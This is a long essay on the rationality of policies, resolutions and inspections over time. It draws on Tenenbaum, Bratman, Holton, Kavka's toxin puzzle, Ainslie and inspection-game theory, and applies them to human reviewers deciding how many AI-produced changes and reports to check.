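Chrisoula Andreou shares much of this view. The self-torturer can't be required to pick the best setting, because there is always another he would prefer to the one he has chosen. But in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, Andreou (2023) objects that Tenenbaum requires too little by accepting any result that is good enough. Suppose the self-torturer considers it satisfactory to stop at setting 0 and great to stop at setting 20. Stopping at 0 then seems irrational, even though it is good enough.

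Andreou distinguishes between ranking options against each other and placing them in categories such as "terrible", "satisfactory" and "great". The rankings can be circular even when the categories are clear. Low settings might be satisfactory, middle ones great and high ones terrible. She proposes that if no option is best, a rational person chooses one that is clearly in the highest category available. If every option is either bad or terrible, a bad one is acceptable.

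In *Rational Powers in Interaction*, Tenenbaum (2023) agrees that categories matter within a single end. Someone who can buy an excellent car for the price of a fairly good one, without sacrificing anything else they care about, has to buy the excellent one. But he doubts that people can sort combinations of different ends, such as a certain amount of money with a certain amount of pain, into overall categories. He asks what would ground those categories, and he doesn't think the strength of the person's desire for each thing could. He allows that the two accounts may differ mainly in how they describe the same choices.

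The difference could matter in a review team. Suppose that reading a tenth of the changes keeps the codebase barely workable, and reading half keeps it in good order. If the programmer thinks that having a codebase in good order and less free time is the better category of outcome overall, Andreou's standard requires her to read about half. On Tenenbaum's account, if all she wants is a workable codebase, she may read only a tenth. A company can avoid the dispute by stating its aim more exactly, for example that a new employee should be able to make a safe change within a week.

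Andreou also questions whether someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. A person who has just turned on the oven to bake a cake is already baking it, even if the kitchen burns down before the cake is done. Similarly, a would-be author who watches television night after night may already be frittering away her life as she watches one more programme. That could make her irrational at that moment, even if watching the programme is harmless in itself.

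Tenenbaum replies that some descriptions of an action are true only if the action succeeds. People can be crossing a street even if they never reach the other side, but they can't have been killing someone who survives. He thinks frittering away a life is like killing in this respect. If the would-be author later reforms, she wasn't frittering her life away, so nobody can hold her accountable for it yet.

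This reply is plausible for a wasted life, but less so for neglect. A programmer who has approved 200 changes unread and intends to carry on is neglecting the codebase today, even if she reforms tomorrow and it recovers. Her manager can criticise this neglect before any lasting harm occurs, without showing that the 200th approval was a mistake by itself. Andreou's view is more useful here, because a manager who has to wait until the pattern is complete will intervene too late.

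### Which checks to skip

Tenenbaum's theory gives little help to a reviewer deciding whether to read the change in front of her. It permits her to read or skip any one change, as long as she reads enough overall. Mayr (2023) presses this objection in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*. He imagines wanting to finish *War and Peace* during a summer holiday while always preferring to go swimming. Each time he asks whether to read a chapter now, the answer is that he may.

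Mayr adds that such a person can't always tell whether he is acting rationally. Tenenbaum describes starting a book and then watching too much football to finish it. He notices this, adopts some rules for himself and completes a decent book. Tenenbaum thinks he pursued the book rationally throughout, because he succeeded, and not by accident. Mayr thinks he was irrational while he was watching too much football, and points out that he couldn't have known then that he would succeed. A principle can hardly guide people if they only find out afterwards whether they followed it.

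Tenenbaum accepts that "Do it enough times" is all the guidance that rationality by itself provides. He compares the author with a nervous skydiver at the open door of a plane. The skydiver has to jump soon, but no theory could specify the exact moment when she must start to bend her legs. Any rule that set such a moment would forbid other, equally good ways of jumping.

White objects that we also need to know when the permission ends. He imagines an academic working on an article when a nearby power station starts to leak radiation. The academic clearly has to leave, because leaving would do the article no harm and staying would considerably shorten his life. The obvious explanation is that people should choose an option that substantially advances one of their projects over one that makes no appreciable difference to any of them. But the same principle would lead the self-torturer to 1,000,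 because each $10,000 is a substantial gain and each refusal makes no appreciable difference to his pain. It would also lead the programmer to drop every reading as soon as she had something more useful to do.

White proposes that the self-torturer choose as if he had made a sensible plan at the start, whether or not he did. He may advance the dial only if that step could have belonged to such a plan. To work out the plan, White borrows a method from Erik Carlson, who compares each setting with all the earlier ones instead of only the last. If neighbouring settings are too close to judge, the self-torturer can compare settings 50 steps apart. He might find that 300 is better than every lower setting in that series, but that 350 is worse than one of them. He should then plan to stop at 300.

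The programmer can do the same with her 300 changes. She might think that leaving 60 unread is better than reading them all, because it saves half an hour and does no visible harm. Leaving 120 unread might be better still, while leaving 180 would be worse than reading everything. A sensible plan would then leave about 120 unread. Once she has skipped that many, under White's rule she may not skip more, even if she never made a plan and one more skip would make no noticeable difference.

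White's rule therefore gives her an answer about this change that Tenenbaum's theory doesn't, at least after she has used up her skips. The rule applies only if she could have foreseen the queue and nothing relevant has changed unexpectedly. If the company switches to a less reliable agent halfway through, she needs to think again. The rule also doesn't help her choose which 120 changes to skip. If the changes differ, she can use *pdL* to choose, since she loses least by skipping those with the lowest *pdL*. But reading only the riskiest changes might not keep her competent, so she may also need to read routine changes in parts of the code she rarely sees.

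### Adopting a definite policy

Tenenbaum thinks that a perfectly rational person could do enough without any rule. Most people can't, so they adopt what he calls intermediate policies, such as writing 2,000 words a week. A stricter policy, such as 300 words a day, makes failure less likely but leaves less room for other things. He describes both inflexibility and procrastination as failings. The inflexible person can't enjoy a sunny day in March because her schedule doesn't allow it, and the procrastinator never gets round to the work.

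In reply to Mayr, Tenenbaum says that someone who expects to fail without a strict policy has to adopt one, because otherwise she isn't taking sufficient means to her end. Mayr would also require precautions when failure is only a serious risk. He thinks a habitual procrastinator should start *War and Peace* now, even though the procrastinator might still finish it if he waits. Mayr's view seems right for a programmer who has fallen behind on her readings before, especially if the codebase would take months to repair.

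Suppose her team adopts a policy of reading 180 of every 300 changes, picked at random by software. She no longer has to decide whether to read each one. If the team lets her choose the 180 herself, the quota still creates a last chance to meet it, which a vague project lacks. When she has 40 readings left to do and 40 changes left in the queue, she can't skip any more, and is like the shopper at the seventh shop. In both versions the team can tell from its records whether she has fallen short, without waiting for the codebase to decay.

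A policy of reading every change gives the programmer a reason to read a particular one only if she has reason to keep to the policy once she has adopted it. Tenenbaum and Raffman don't assume that she does. The policy also doesn't specify what counts as reading. Tenenbaum notes that even someone with a strict schedule from nine to seven can waste the day in breaks. Similarly, the programmer can open all 180 changes but give each a second less attention than the one before, until she is only skimming, even though no single second matters.

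Choosing the quota raises the original puzzle. As far as anyone can tell, a codebase is no worse when its reviewers read 179 changes than when they read 180. A manager who compares each month's quota only with the previous month's can cut it by one reading every month until nobody reads anything, without making a cut that anyone notices. White's method prevents this if she compares each proposed quota with all the earlier ones.

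## The item that looks safe, and whether to keep to the policy this time

Suppose the programmer gives up on quotas and, knowing she will want to skip some changes by late afternoon, resolves to read every one. A resolution is an intention meant to withstand an expected temptation. She has 2,000 changes to review this quarter. Reading one takes a minute and saves 1.1 minutes of repairs on average, so reading them all saves a net 200 minutes. On Thursday afternoon she reaches a change that seems only to correct the spelling on a help page. If it is as harmless as it looks, reading it wastes a minute.

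She adopted the policy to save time, so it seems odd to follow it when it wastes time. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised a similar objection to rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rules with the best consequences even when breaking one would do more good. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives the example of a promise to a dying person on a desert island, where breaking it would have the best consequences. Smart called following the rule in such a case "superstitious rule-worship".

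But the programmer can reason the same way about every change that looks harmless, and most changes do. If she skips them all, she no longer has a policy of reading everything, and she will approve some changes that only looked harmless.

### Leaving a settled question alone

Michael Bratman starts from two reasons people make plans. They have limited time to deliberate when they have to act, so they settle some questions beforehand, and they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. Plans would be little use for either purpose if people kept reopening them, so a person normally keeps a plan unless something relevant changes.

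Even then, she may do better not to reconsider. Bratman imagines deciding to go to the theatre and finding on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he thought it over, he might rightly prefer a concert. But thinking it over takes time and could upset his other plans, and these drawbacks might outweigh the benefit of switching. In that case it is reasonable to see the play.

People rarely calculate whether to reconsider a policy. They rely on habit, and Bratman judges a habit by its long-run effects. If the programmer generally does well by not reconsidering her policy, she can reasonably read the spelling correction without asking whether it is worth a minute of her time.

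Bratman limits this defence to avoid rule worship. If it is obvious to someone that she would do better to drop her plan, even allowing for the effort of rethinking it, she has to reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgment. So if the change is obviously harmless, the programmer can't justify reading it by pointing to her habit.

The exception matters a lot in her case. She has reason to distrust her judgment if she is tired and wants to go home, or if past changes that looked harmless contained errors as often as the rest. If errors were as common in those changes, reading this one saves 1.1 minutes like any other, and skipping it loses a tenth of a minute. Reviewers do misjudge such things, as participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study did when a process that looked reasonable produced a wrong answer.

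Bratman suggests that a different standard may suit someone designing a machine that plans with limited resources. The designer can install whichever habits of reconsideration work best overall, even if they sometimes make the machine keep to a plan when dropping it would obviously be better. Smart's charge of rule worship applies to a person who accepts the reason for a rule, can see that the reason doesn't apply this time, and follows the rule anyway. A company could therefore make an AI reviewer read every change without risking rule worship, though it would still pay for the unnecessary readings.

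### Foreseen regret

"Obviously better" is a poor test under temptation, because giving in can seem obviously better at the time. Bratman therefore adds a condition about regret in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999). Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman rejects two simpler views. Under the first, people can't change a plan when their ranking of the options changes, and the second can't explain why they should sometimes keep the plan anyway.

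In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman describes someone who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party. She knows that at the party she will think it better to have more, and that she would regret doing so afterwards. The regret she foresees is a reason to keep the resolution.

This supports the programmer's policy better than it supports reading this particular change. She will regret skipping hundreds of changes if she then spends weeks on repairs, but she will hardly regret skipping one spelling correction unless it leads her to skip others. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) offers a counterexample to Bratman's condition and replaces it with one about self-trust. On that approach, the programmer would ask whether she could rely on herself when she made the resolution, and skipping one spelling correction might matter more to her self-trust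 than to the code.

By 2017, Bratman thought that resisting temptation often depends on a further aim, governing one's own conduct over time. If the person at the party stops at one drink, she acts against what she then thinks best, and if she has more, she breaks the connection between her plans and her actions. But if she cares enough about governing herself over time, that can change her view of what is best, so that she keeps the resolution willingly. Other concerns may outweigh this aim. Bratman also says it is merely stubborn to keep a plan after learning of a conclusive reason to change it, so a programmer who discovers that her policy wastes time can drop it without failing to govern herself.

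### Refusing to reopen the question

Richard Holton's account concerns the moment of temptation. Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, defines weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily because of the desires it was meant to defeat. Philosophers usually define it as acting against one's own judgment. On Holton's definition, giving up a resolution isn't always weak-willed. Someone who resolves out of curiosity to go without water for two days, and finds after one day that the thirst is far worse than expected, would be stubborn to continue.

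Holton thinks people keep a resolution mainly by refusing to reconsider it, which takes effort. He says they can still rehearse it, reminding themselves of the resolution and their reasons for it without suspending it. Reconsidering is risky because once they suspend the resolution, they may find the temptation impossible to resist.

Holton's evidence includes Walter Mischel's experiments with young children, who could have one cookie at once or two if they waited. Children who could see the cookies waited less well, whether they saw one cookie or two. The children who waited best sang, covered their eyes or took a nap, and only occasionally reminded themselves what they were waiting for. Holton also compares willpower to a muscle that tires with use. That comparison now looks weaker, since 23 laboratories tried to reproduce the effect in a 2016 study led by Martin Hagger and found almost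 none.

Temptation also changes what people believe. By five o'clock, the programmer may sincerely think that reading this change is pointless. If she reads it anyway, she seems to be acting against her own judgment. Holton's *Rational Resolve* (2004) argues that it can be rational for her not to reconsider either what she will do or what would be best. She then never forms the belief that reading the change is pointless, as she would have if she had reconsidered.

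Holton points out that nobody can obey an instruction not to think of the number two, but most people can easily avoid doing a long multiplication. Similarly, a reviewer can't help noticing that a change looks harmless, but she can avoid working through the argument for skipping the check.

In the fuller account in Holton's 2009 book, a resolution consists of an intention to act and a second intention that protects the first. Liberman argues in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that temptation can overcome the second intention too. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises a similar worry, that any extra reasons behind the second intention will seem weak beside a vivid temptation. If the programmer no longer cares about reading the change, she may also not care that she resolved to ignore such feelings.

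Holton's advice protects bad policies as well as good ones. If a fifth of the changes the reviewer checks really are harmless, her policy wastes 400 minutes a quarter, and she will never find out if she always refuses to reconsider it. She could keep to the policy on Thursday afternoon and reconsider it on Monday morning, when she isn't tempted to skip a check.

### The toxin puzzle

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier go further than Bratman and Holton. They think it can be rational to carry out a part of a plan that brings no further benefit, because the plan was worth adopting. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents a case that philosophers use to test this view.

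A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the time to drink it. The contract forbids tricks such as hypnosis or hiring someone to punish you if you don't drink.

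You would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink it, and it is hard to see how you can intend to. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, because reasons for action limit our intentions just as evidence limits our beliefs.

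McClennen thinks you should be a "resolute chooser" who forms the intention, takes the money and drinks the toxin, because people who carry out such plans can win the million. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a person must be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she carries it out. Gauthier reaches the same verdict by comparing the whole plan with never having adopted it. After drinking the toxin, you are sick but a million richer than if you had never adopted the plan.

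Bratman disagrees, because by the afternoon drinking the toxin would obviously be silly. His condition about regret leads to the same conclusion, since you would be glad afterwards that you hadn't drunk it.

Many philosophers also object that an intention can't create its own reason. If deciding to do something gave you a reason to do it, you could make any pointless act reasonable just by deciding on it. Bratman calls this the bootstrapping problem. McClennen can reply that the reason comes from the benefits of being resolute, not from the intention. But that mainly explains why it would be useful to be a person who drinks the toxin. Drinking it earns you nothing more, because you already have the money by then.

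In Kavka's case, the whole benefit comes from intending to act, whereas the programmer finds errors only by reading the changes. If the spelling correction is harmless, she loses none of the policy's benefit by skipping it. McClennen's argument also applies only to a plan worth adopting, and a plan that exempted such changes might have been better from the start.

Resolute choice is more convincing as a response to temptation. Ferrero (2008), in *What good is a diachronic will?*, gives the example of a dieter who could hide fattening food so that she won't eat it. If she refuses the food because she had decided to, she gets the same result without the trouble of hiding it. The programmer could likewise install software that blocks approval until she has opened every file, but she doesn't need the software if she can keep to her resolution.

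### Whether an earlier decision has any authority

Some philosophers think past decisions must give us reasons, because otherwise we couldn't act on them freely. If the programmer reads a change on Thursday only because she decided to on Monday, she seems to be taking orders from her earlier self. David Velleman argues that a decision must give her a reason to carry it out if it is to guide her later conduct without controlling her.

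Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy* that there is no such problem. In their example, a person decides at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch and buys one at noon. Nobody is manipulating her, because she made the decision herself. The supposed problem treats the person at breakfast and the person at noon as two agents, although the philosophers who raise it agree that there is only one.

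They add that an extra reason would make things worse. The person wanted the burrito because it would be delicious, but on Velleman's view she now eats it at least partly to preserve her autonomy. Giving someone a new reason to do what you want can also be a way of coercing them, as when a robber says "your money or your life".

The programmer can therefore read the change because she decided to, and her reason for reading can be that reading finds errors. She is acting on her own intention as much as if she had just formed it. But if she has changed her mind, this argument gives her no reason to keep to the earlier decision. Nefsky and Tenenbaum say another argument might still show that past decisions create reasons.

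They also discuss people who refuse to reconsider. A woman who has promised her aunt a quilt by the next day expects to be tempted by an evening of karaoke, so she repeats "quilt for auntie!" to keep herself from reopening the question. Someone else dives into a cold pool for a lost wedding ring and keeps telling herself to get it, because she fears she would give up if she thought about the discomfort. The diver made no earlier plan, so her case suggests that the reason not to reconsider is the risk of thinking badly under temptation, rather than any special authority of past decisions. A programmer halfway through a tedious file can do what the diver does, even if she never adopted a policy.

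### When one lapse predicts the next

Sarah Paul thinks breaking a decision does indirect harm. It gives a person evidence that her decisions don't settle what she will do, which makes it harder for her to rely on them later. Nefsky and Tenenbaum also object to this view, saying that she would then keep to her decisions in order to protect her ability to rely on them, instead of for her original reasons. But a reviewer can read a change both to find errors and to avoid setting a bad precedent.

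The psychiatrist George Ainslie made precedent the centre of his theory of willpower. He argues that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, meaning a reward loses much of its value over the first short delay and less over each later one. Suppose, to exaggerate, that a reward due in *t* days is worth 1/(1 + *t*) of its full size to someone today. If she can have €1 now or €1.60 tomorrow, the larger reward is worth only €0.80 to her, so she takes the euro.

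Now suppose she faces the same choice on each of five days and considers all five together. The small rewards are worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about €2.28 today. The larger ones, each a day later, are worth 1.6 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6), or €2.32. She now prefers to wait every time, although her way of discounting hasn't changed.

In real life, she usually remains free to choose again tomorrow. Ainslie answers that she treats today's choice as a sign of what she will choose on the other days. For this to work with smoking, Holton says, the smoker must believe that she will give up for good if she resists this cigarette, and that she won't if she smokes it. Holton doubts that a reasonable person would believe either. Resisting often gets harder over the first few weeks, and many people give up only after several failed attempts.

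But precedent can matter without such certainty. Suppose that skipping the spelling correction saves the programmer one minute but raises the chance that she will abandon the policy by one percentage point. Abandoning it now would lose her 200 minutes, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 200, or two minutes. She should therefore read the change even if it is certainly harmless, and the same holds for any increase above the break-even point of half a percentage point.

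The argument weakens as the queue gets shorter. With 1,000 changes left, the policy is worth only another 100 minutes, and the expected loss from skipping a check equals the minute she would save. With fewer left, she should skip, unless she expects another queue next quarter.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2004) built an economic model of this idea in *Willpower and Personal Rules*. A person in their model doesn't know how strong her willpower is and judges it partly by what she remembers doing. If she remembers giving in, she is less confident that she will resist future temptations, so she sees less point in resisting the current one. Because she foresees this, she may resist today to protect her confidence in her willpower.

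The model also explains why people sometimes keep rules too rigidly. Someone who expects to remember what she did but not why may refuse an exception that would do her good, because it could later look to her like weakness. This suggests that if the programmer writes "spelling only, not read" beside the change, she will be less likely to remember skipping it as a lapse.

### Causing the loss or only predicting it

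The one-point rise could occur because skipping this change weakens the programmer's habit or lowers her confidence, which makes her more likely to abandon the policy. Or tiredness could make her more likely both to skip the change and to abandon the policy. In that case, reading the change wouldn't make her more likely to keep to the policy.

Suppose only 0.3 of the one percentage point is causal, and the rest reflects tiredness. Under causal decision theory, people should consider only what their act would bring about. Skipping then loses an expected 0.6 minutes and saves one, so the programmer should skip. Under evidential decision theory, people should consider how likely each outcome is given that they perform the act. The expected loss is then the full two minutes, so she should read.

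The two theories disagree less if she knows how tired she is. She then learns nothing new about her tiredness by skipping, so even the evidential theory leaves only the 0.6 minutes to consider. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the lapse is evidence of weak willpower, but the person's later reaction to that evidence is an effect of the lapse, so both theories count it.

Kavka's story contains the same contrast. The man tries to find out whether earlier winners of the million drank the toxin. If they nearly always had, drinking would be good evidence of having won, and an evidential theorist might see a reason to drink, at least before checking the bank account. A causal theorist would see none, because drinking in the afternoon can't affect a payment made that morning.

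Policy-based theories evaluate the rule behind a choice instead of the choice alone. They include McClennen's and Gauthier's views and functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017. Under such a theory, it can be rational for the man to drink if the scanner can detect whether he really would. The programmer should ask what would happen if she skipped every change that looked like this one.

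Suppose 400 of her 2,000 changes look equally harmless. If all 400 are harmless, skipping them saves 400 minutes and raises the policy's value from 200 minutes to 600. Skipping them is then better even if there is up to a two-thirds chance that it leads her to abandon the policy at once. If they are as risky as the other changes, skipping them loses 40 minutes. So a policy-based theory doesn't automatically favour reading everything. Whether she should skip these changes depends on how often harmless-looking changes contain errors and whether she can confine her skipping to them.

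A company could test whether skipping one check makes programmers more likely to skip later ones. It could put an especially harmless-looking change early in the queues of some programmers, chosen at random, and give the others an ordinary change at the same point. Both groups would be about equally tired. If the first group skipped the early change more often and then read fewer of the later changes than the second group, the early skipping probably contributed to the later skipping.

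### Experiments on linked choices

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested Ainslie's prediction in 2001. They offered students a series of choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, using money in one experiment and pizza in another. Students chose the larger reward more often when they had to decide for the whole series at once. There was a smaller increase when students chose one at a time but the researchers suggested that their current choice indicated how they would choose in future.

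In a 2007 study, Uzma Khan and Ravi Dhar offered students either a low-fat yogurt or a large cookie. Among students who thought this was the only occasion, 57% took the cookie, compared with 83% of those who knew they would have the same choice the following week. Khan and Dhar explained that people are optimistic about their future choices, so they take the cookie now and expect to choose the yogurt next time.

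The two results are compatible. Kirby and Guastello's strongest effect came when one decision settled the whole series, which left no later choice to be optimistic about. Khan and Dhar's students could still choose differently later, and nobody told them that this week's choice predicted next week's. A programmer with a long queue is more like these students. Reminding her that she has 2,000 changes to read could make it easier to skip this one, because she can plan to be careful with the rest. Telling her that programmers who skip early tend to keep skipping might work better, if it is true.

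Neither experiment involved reviewers. People give up a cookie for their own later benefit, whereas a caseworker who skips a file may harm someone else.

### If-then plans and exceptions written in advance

Holton notes that resolutions work much better with what the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". In a 1997 experiment, Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter asked students to write a report on how they spent Christmas Eve and send it in within the next two days. About 70% of those who had chosen a time and place to write it met the deadline, compared with about a third of the others.

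Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in 2006. The average effect was 0.65 standard deviations, which would put a typical person with a plan ahead of about 74% of people without one. The tests mostly concerned goals such as exercising, eating better or finishing a task, not reviewing. Many of the plans also covered actions that people had to remember only once or a few times. A programmer would have to carry out her plan hundreds of times, and doing so might become as automatic as clicking approve.

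An if-then plan could still help when a change looks safe, because it turns the tempting thought into a cue to check. The programmer might decide that whenever she thinks "this one is fine", she will open the list of files the change alters. She then doesn't have to judge at that moment whether the thought is right.

She can also add an exception to the plan on Monday morning, such as letting herself approve a change without reading it if it alters only the text of help pages. Software can check that condition, so the decision doesn't depend on how tired she is. To find out whether the exception is safe, she could still read a random one in ten of the exempt changes. That would take 40 minutes a quarter if 400 changes qualified. At most a few of those 40 readings would reveal an error, so a single serious error should make her reconsider the exception.

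## Announced inspections, when those under review respond to the policy

In most of the cases so far, checking does not affect how many errors arrive. An AI system that gets one housing claim in 200 wrong does so whether or not anyone opens the files. But people can change their behavior when they know they might be checked. Drivers slow down on a road where they know the police sometimes measure speeds, even on days when no police are there. If the people under review respond like this, a check can be part of a worthwhile policy even if it finds nothing.

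Suppose a firm pays a freelance researcher to verify the sources in AI-drafted reports. Verifying a report takes him an hour, but he can submit it without doing the work. A reviewer at the firm can spend an hour going through his notes, which always show whether he did it. If she catches him, he has to do the hour's work and loses four hours' pay. If the firm accepts an unverified report, it loses 50 hours on average.

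Game theorists call this an inspection game. Dresher analysed an early version for the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). The inspector could examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. According to the survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995), the subject grew out of such arms control problems and now covers many activities in which inspection is mandatory. Tax audits and fare evasion are common examples.

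### How often each side gives in

The producer gains *g* = 1 hour from an undetected violation and loses *f* = 4 hours if the reviewer catches him. As before, a check takes *k* = 1 hour, and a violation that passes causes a loss of *L* = 50 hours.

If the reviewer always checked, the researcher would always verify, and her checks would be a waste of time. If she therefore stopped checking, he would stop verifying, and she would do better to check everything. The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which she checks and he verifies at random, with probabilities such that neither would gain by changing.

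Suppose she checks with probability *c*. A violation then gains him, on average,

*g*(1 − *c*) − *fc*

This is zero when *c* = *g*/(*g* + *f*). He always violates if she checks less often than that, and never does if she checks more often.

Suppose he violates with probability *v*. She loses *vL* on average if she doesn't check and *k* if she does. These losses are equal when *v* = *k*/*L*, which is the break-even point of the rule *p* × *d* × *L* > *k* for a check that never misses. In the benefits office, *p* was a property of the AI system, but here the violation rate settles at exactly that break-even point.

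With these figures, she checks 20% of reports and he leaves 2% unverified. Her checks take an average of 0.2 hours per report, and the violations she misses add 0.02 × 0.8 × 50, or 0.8 hours. The total is one hour per report, the same as checking every one would take.

### Announcing the rate

In 1966 Michael Maschler changed the game by letting the inspector announce her checking rate and commit to it. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes her using a "roulette wheel" or another random device whose probability can be verified. Suppose the reviewer commits to checking 21% of reports. If the researcher skips the verification, he now gains 0.79 hours on average and loses 0.84, so he verifies every report. The reviewer's average loss falls from 1 hour per report to 0.21.

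She makes almost exactly as many checks as before, but the violations have stopped. The researcher is no worse off, because his violations in the original game gained him nothing on average. The rate has to be slightly above 20% because at exactly 20% he has no reason to prefer complying.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, model safeguards inspections in which the inspector tells the inspected party the procedures beforehand. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party complies.

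Every check the reviewer makes now finds a properly verified report, so each one is worthless when judged by *pdL*. But if she never checked, the researcher would never verify, and the firm would lose 50 hours per report. The policy therefore saves 49.79 hours per report, or about 237 hours for every check she makes. The whole saving arises because the researcher knows in advance how likely she is to check, and so verifies his reports.

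A record of checks that found nothing is therefore poor evidence that checking is useless, but it is also poor evidence that checking works, since a conscientious researcher would have produced the same record without inspections. According to *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on the subject, those under inspection behave legally in the vast majority of cases. To find out whether inspections change behavior, the firm could announce a lower inspection rate to some researchers, chosen at random, and compare how often the two groups leave reports unverified.

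The cut-off at 20% is sharp only because there is one researcher with a known gain. If researchers' gains were spread evenly between zero and two hours, checking 20% of reports would deter half of them, 21% would deter 53%, and a third would deter everyone. A small change in the announced rate would then have a small effect on violations.

Deterrence also depends on how carefully the reviewer looks. If a check catches a violation with probability *d*, the researcher's chance of being caught is *c* × *d*, which must exceed 20% to deter him. With a *d* of 60%, she must check more than a third of the reports. If she skims so quickly that *d* is below 20%, he does better by violating even if she opens every report.

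### Why the commitment is hard to keep

By the time a report arrives, the researcher has either verified it or not, and checking it can't change that. If the reviewer is confident that he complied, she expects to spend an hour and find nothing. She resembles the man in Kavka's toxin puzzle, who has to carry out an intention after he has already been rewarded for having it. If the researcher expects her to skip the check, he will ignore the announcement, and they will be back to 20% checked and 2% unverified. Von Stengel notes that the better outcome requires commitment power, because an inspector would otherwise not inspect someone who complies.

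Unlike Kavka's man, she may influence what other people do later. Suppose 100 reports are still to come. If researchers stop believing her announcement, she loses 1 hour per report instead of 0.21, or 79 more hours in total. Skipping one check saves an hour, so she should make the check if skipping it would raise the chance that they stop believing her by more than about 1.3 percentage points. If nobody can tell whether she checks, skipping can't affect what they believe, so this gives her no reason to check.

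The firm can make the commitment more credible by taking the choice away from her and having software decide at random whether to check each report after the researcher submits it. A separate draw for each report is better than a fixed number of checks. In Dresher's game, the inspected party can count the inspector's visits, and once the inspector has used them all, nothing deters a violation. With separate draws, every report has the same 21% chance of a check, however many were checked earlier in the week.

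The firm can also record how many reports it selected and how many the reviewer opened, and share both counts with each researcher, who can then compare them with the announced rate. Over 1,000 reports, a rate of 21% should produce between about 185 and 235 checks. A total of 90 would show that the firm had broken its promise.

Records of opened files don't prove that the reviewer read them, so someone also has to audit her. This is another inspection game, in which she is the potential violator. If she saves an hour by skipping a check and loses 19 hours' pay when caught, auditing slightly more than 5% of her checks is enough, or about one report in a hundred. But an auditor who only rereads the reports she approved can't tell whether she checked them, because the researcher verified them all either way. The auditor has to look at evidence of her work, such as notes on the sources she followed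 up, or slip in unverified reports, as annotation firms do with planted errors.

The auditor, too, will usually find everything in order and may be tempted to stop checking. The firm can't solve this by adding auditors indefinitely. At some level it needs someone with a separate reason to check, such as a client who is entitled to see the audit results.

### Penalties and inspections in the laboratory

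In the mixed equilibrium, raising the penalty doesn't reduce violations, though a firm might prefer it because it seems cheaper than checking more. If the researcher stood to lose 19 hours' pay instead of four, the reviewer would check only 5% of reports, but the researcher would still leave 2% unverified, because that share, *k*/*L*, doesn't depend on the penalty, *f*. The reviewer's combined loss from checking and from missed violations would still be one hour per report. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) describes this as a general result of strategic reasoning, in which each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

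When the reviewer announces her checking rate, the higher penalty does help. She then has to check only slightly more than 5% of reports to deter every violation, which takes an average of about 0.05 hours per report instead of 0.2.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the equilibrium with 196 people in Leipzig. Half could steal money that others had earned in a quiz, and the other half could pay to inspect them. Everyone made 30 decisions. A theft gained 5 points, and a thief who was caught was fined 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the others. In theory, the higher fine should have reduced inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%.

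The higher penalty reduced inspections, but by much less. In the experiment that began with the low penalty, the inspection rate was typically 48–56% before the increase and 31–40% after it. Thefts also fell, from 54–66% to 33–46%. A second experiment, with the penalties in the opposite order, gave a similar pattern. Simulated players whose decisions were about half random reproduced these results fairly well. Rauhut and Junker conclude that penalties deter people because people don't reason as strategically as the theory assumes.

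A recent experiment found that penalties and inspections can rise together. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three. One member of each group could take money meant for the German Red Cross. Another chose how likely the group was to detect this, and paid more for a higher chance. The people in charge of detection chose higher chances when a participant had deliberately set a higher penalty, the opposite of what the simple inspection game predicts. They did not do so when a computer drew the penalty at random. The pattern is less certain for the highest penalties, because few participants chose them.

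The potential takers knew the penalty but not the chance of detection. Higher penalties reduced taking but hardly changed people's average estimate of that chance, because about a third expected more detection with higher penalties and about a third expected less. A firm that wants researchers to expect more checks therefore has to tell them how often it checks.

Inspectors could not announce an inspection rate and commit to it in either experiment. The evidence is therefore more relevant to the original game, and to how people interpret penalties, than to Maschler's prediction that an announced rate brings full compliance.

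### Which errors respond to review

Announcing inspections doesn't make ordinary AI errors less likely, so a caseworker can't justify opening a file by saying that her readiness to look prevents them. She has to rely on *pdL*, unless someone or something upstream adjusts to what she does.

People who pass on AI-written work can adjust to an inspection policy, but inspectors who look for errors may find it hard to catch those who haven't read the work. Suppose an analyst sends AI-drafted briefs to a partner without reading them, and 2% of the drafts contain a wrong figure. Even if the partner checks every brief perfectly, the analyst's neglect shows up only once in 50 briefs. To deter it, the penalty has to be more than 49 times what the analyst saves by not reading. As with annotators paid for accuracy, better AI makes the problem worse, unless the partner asks for evidence of the reading,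 such as a copy of the filing with each figure marked.

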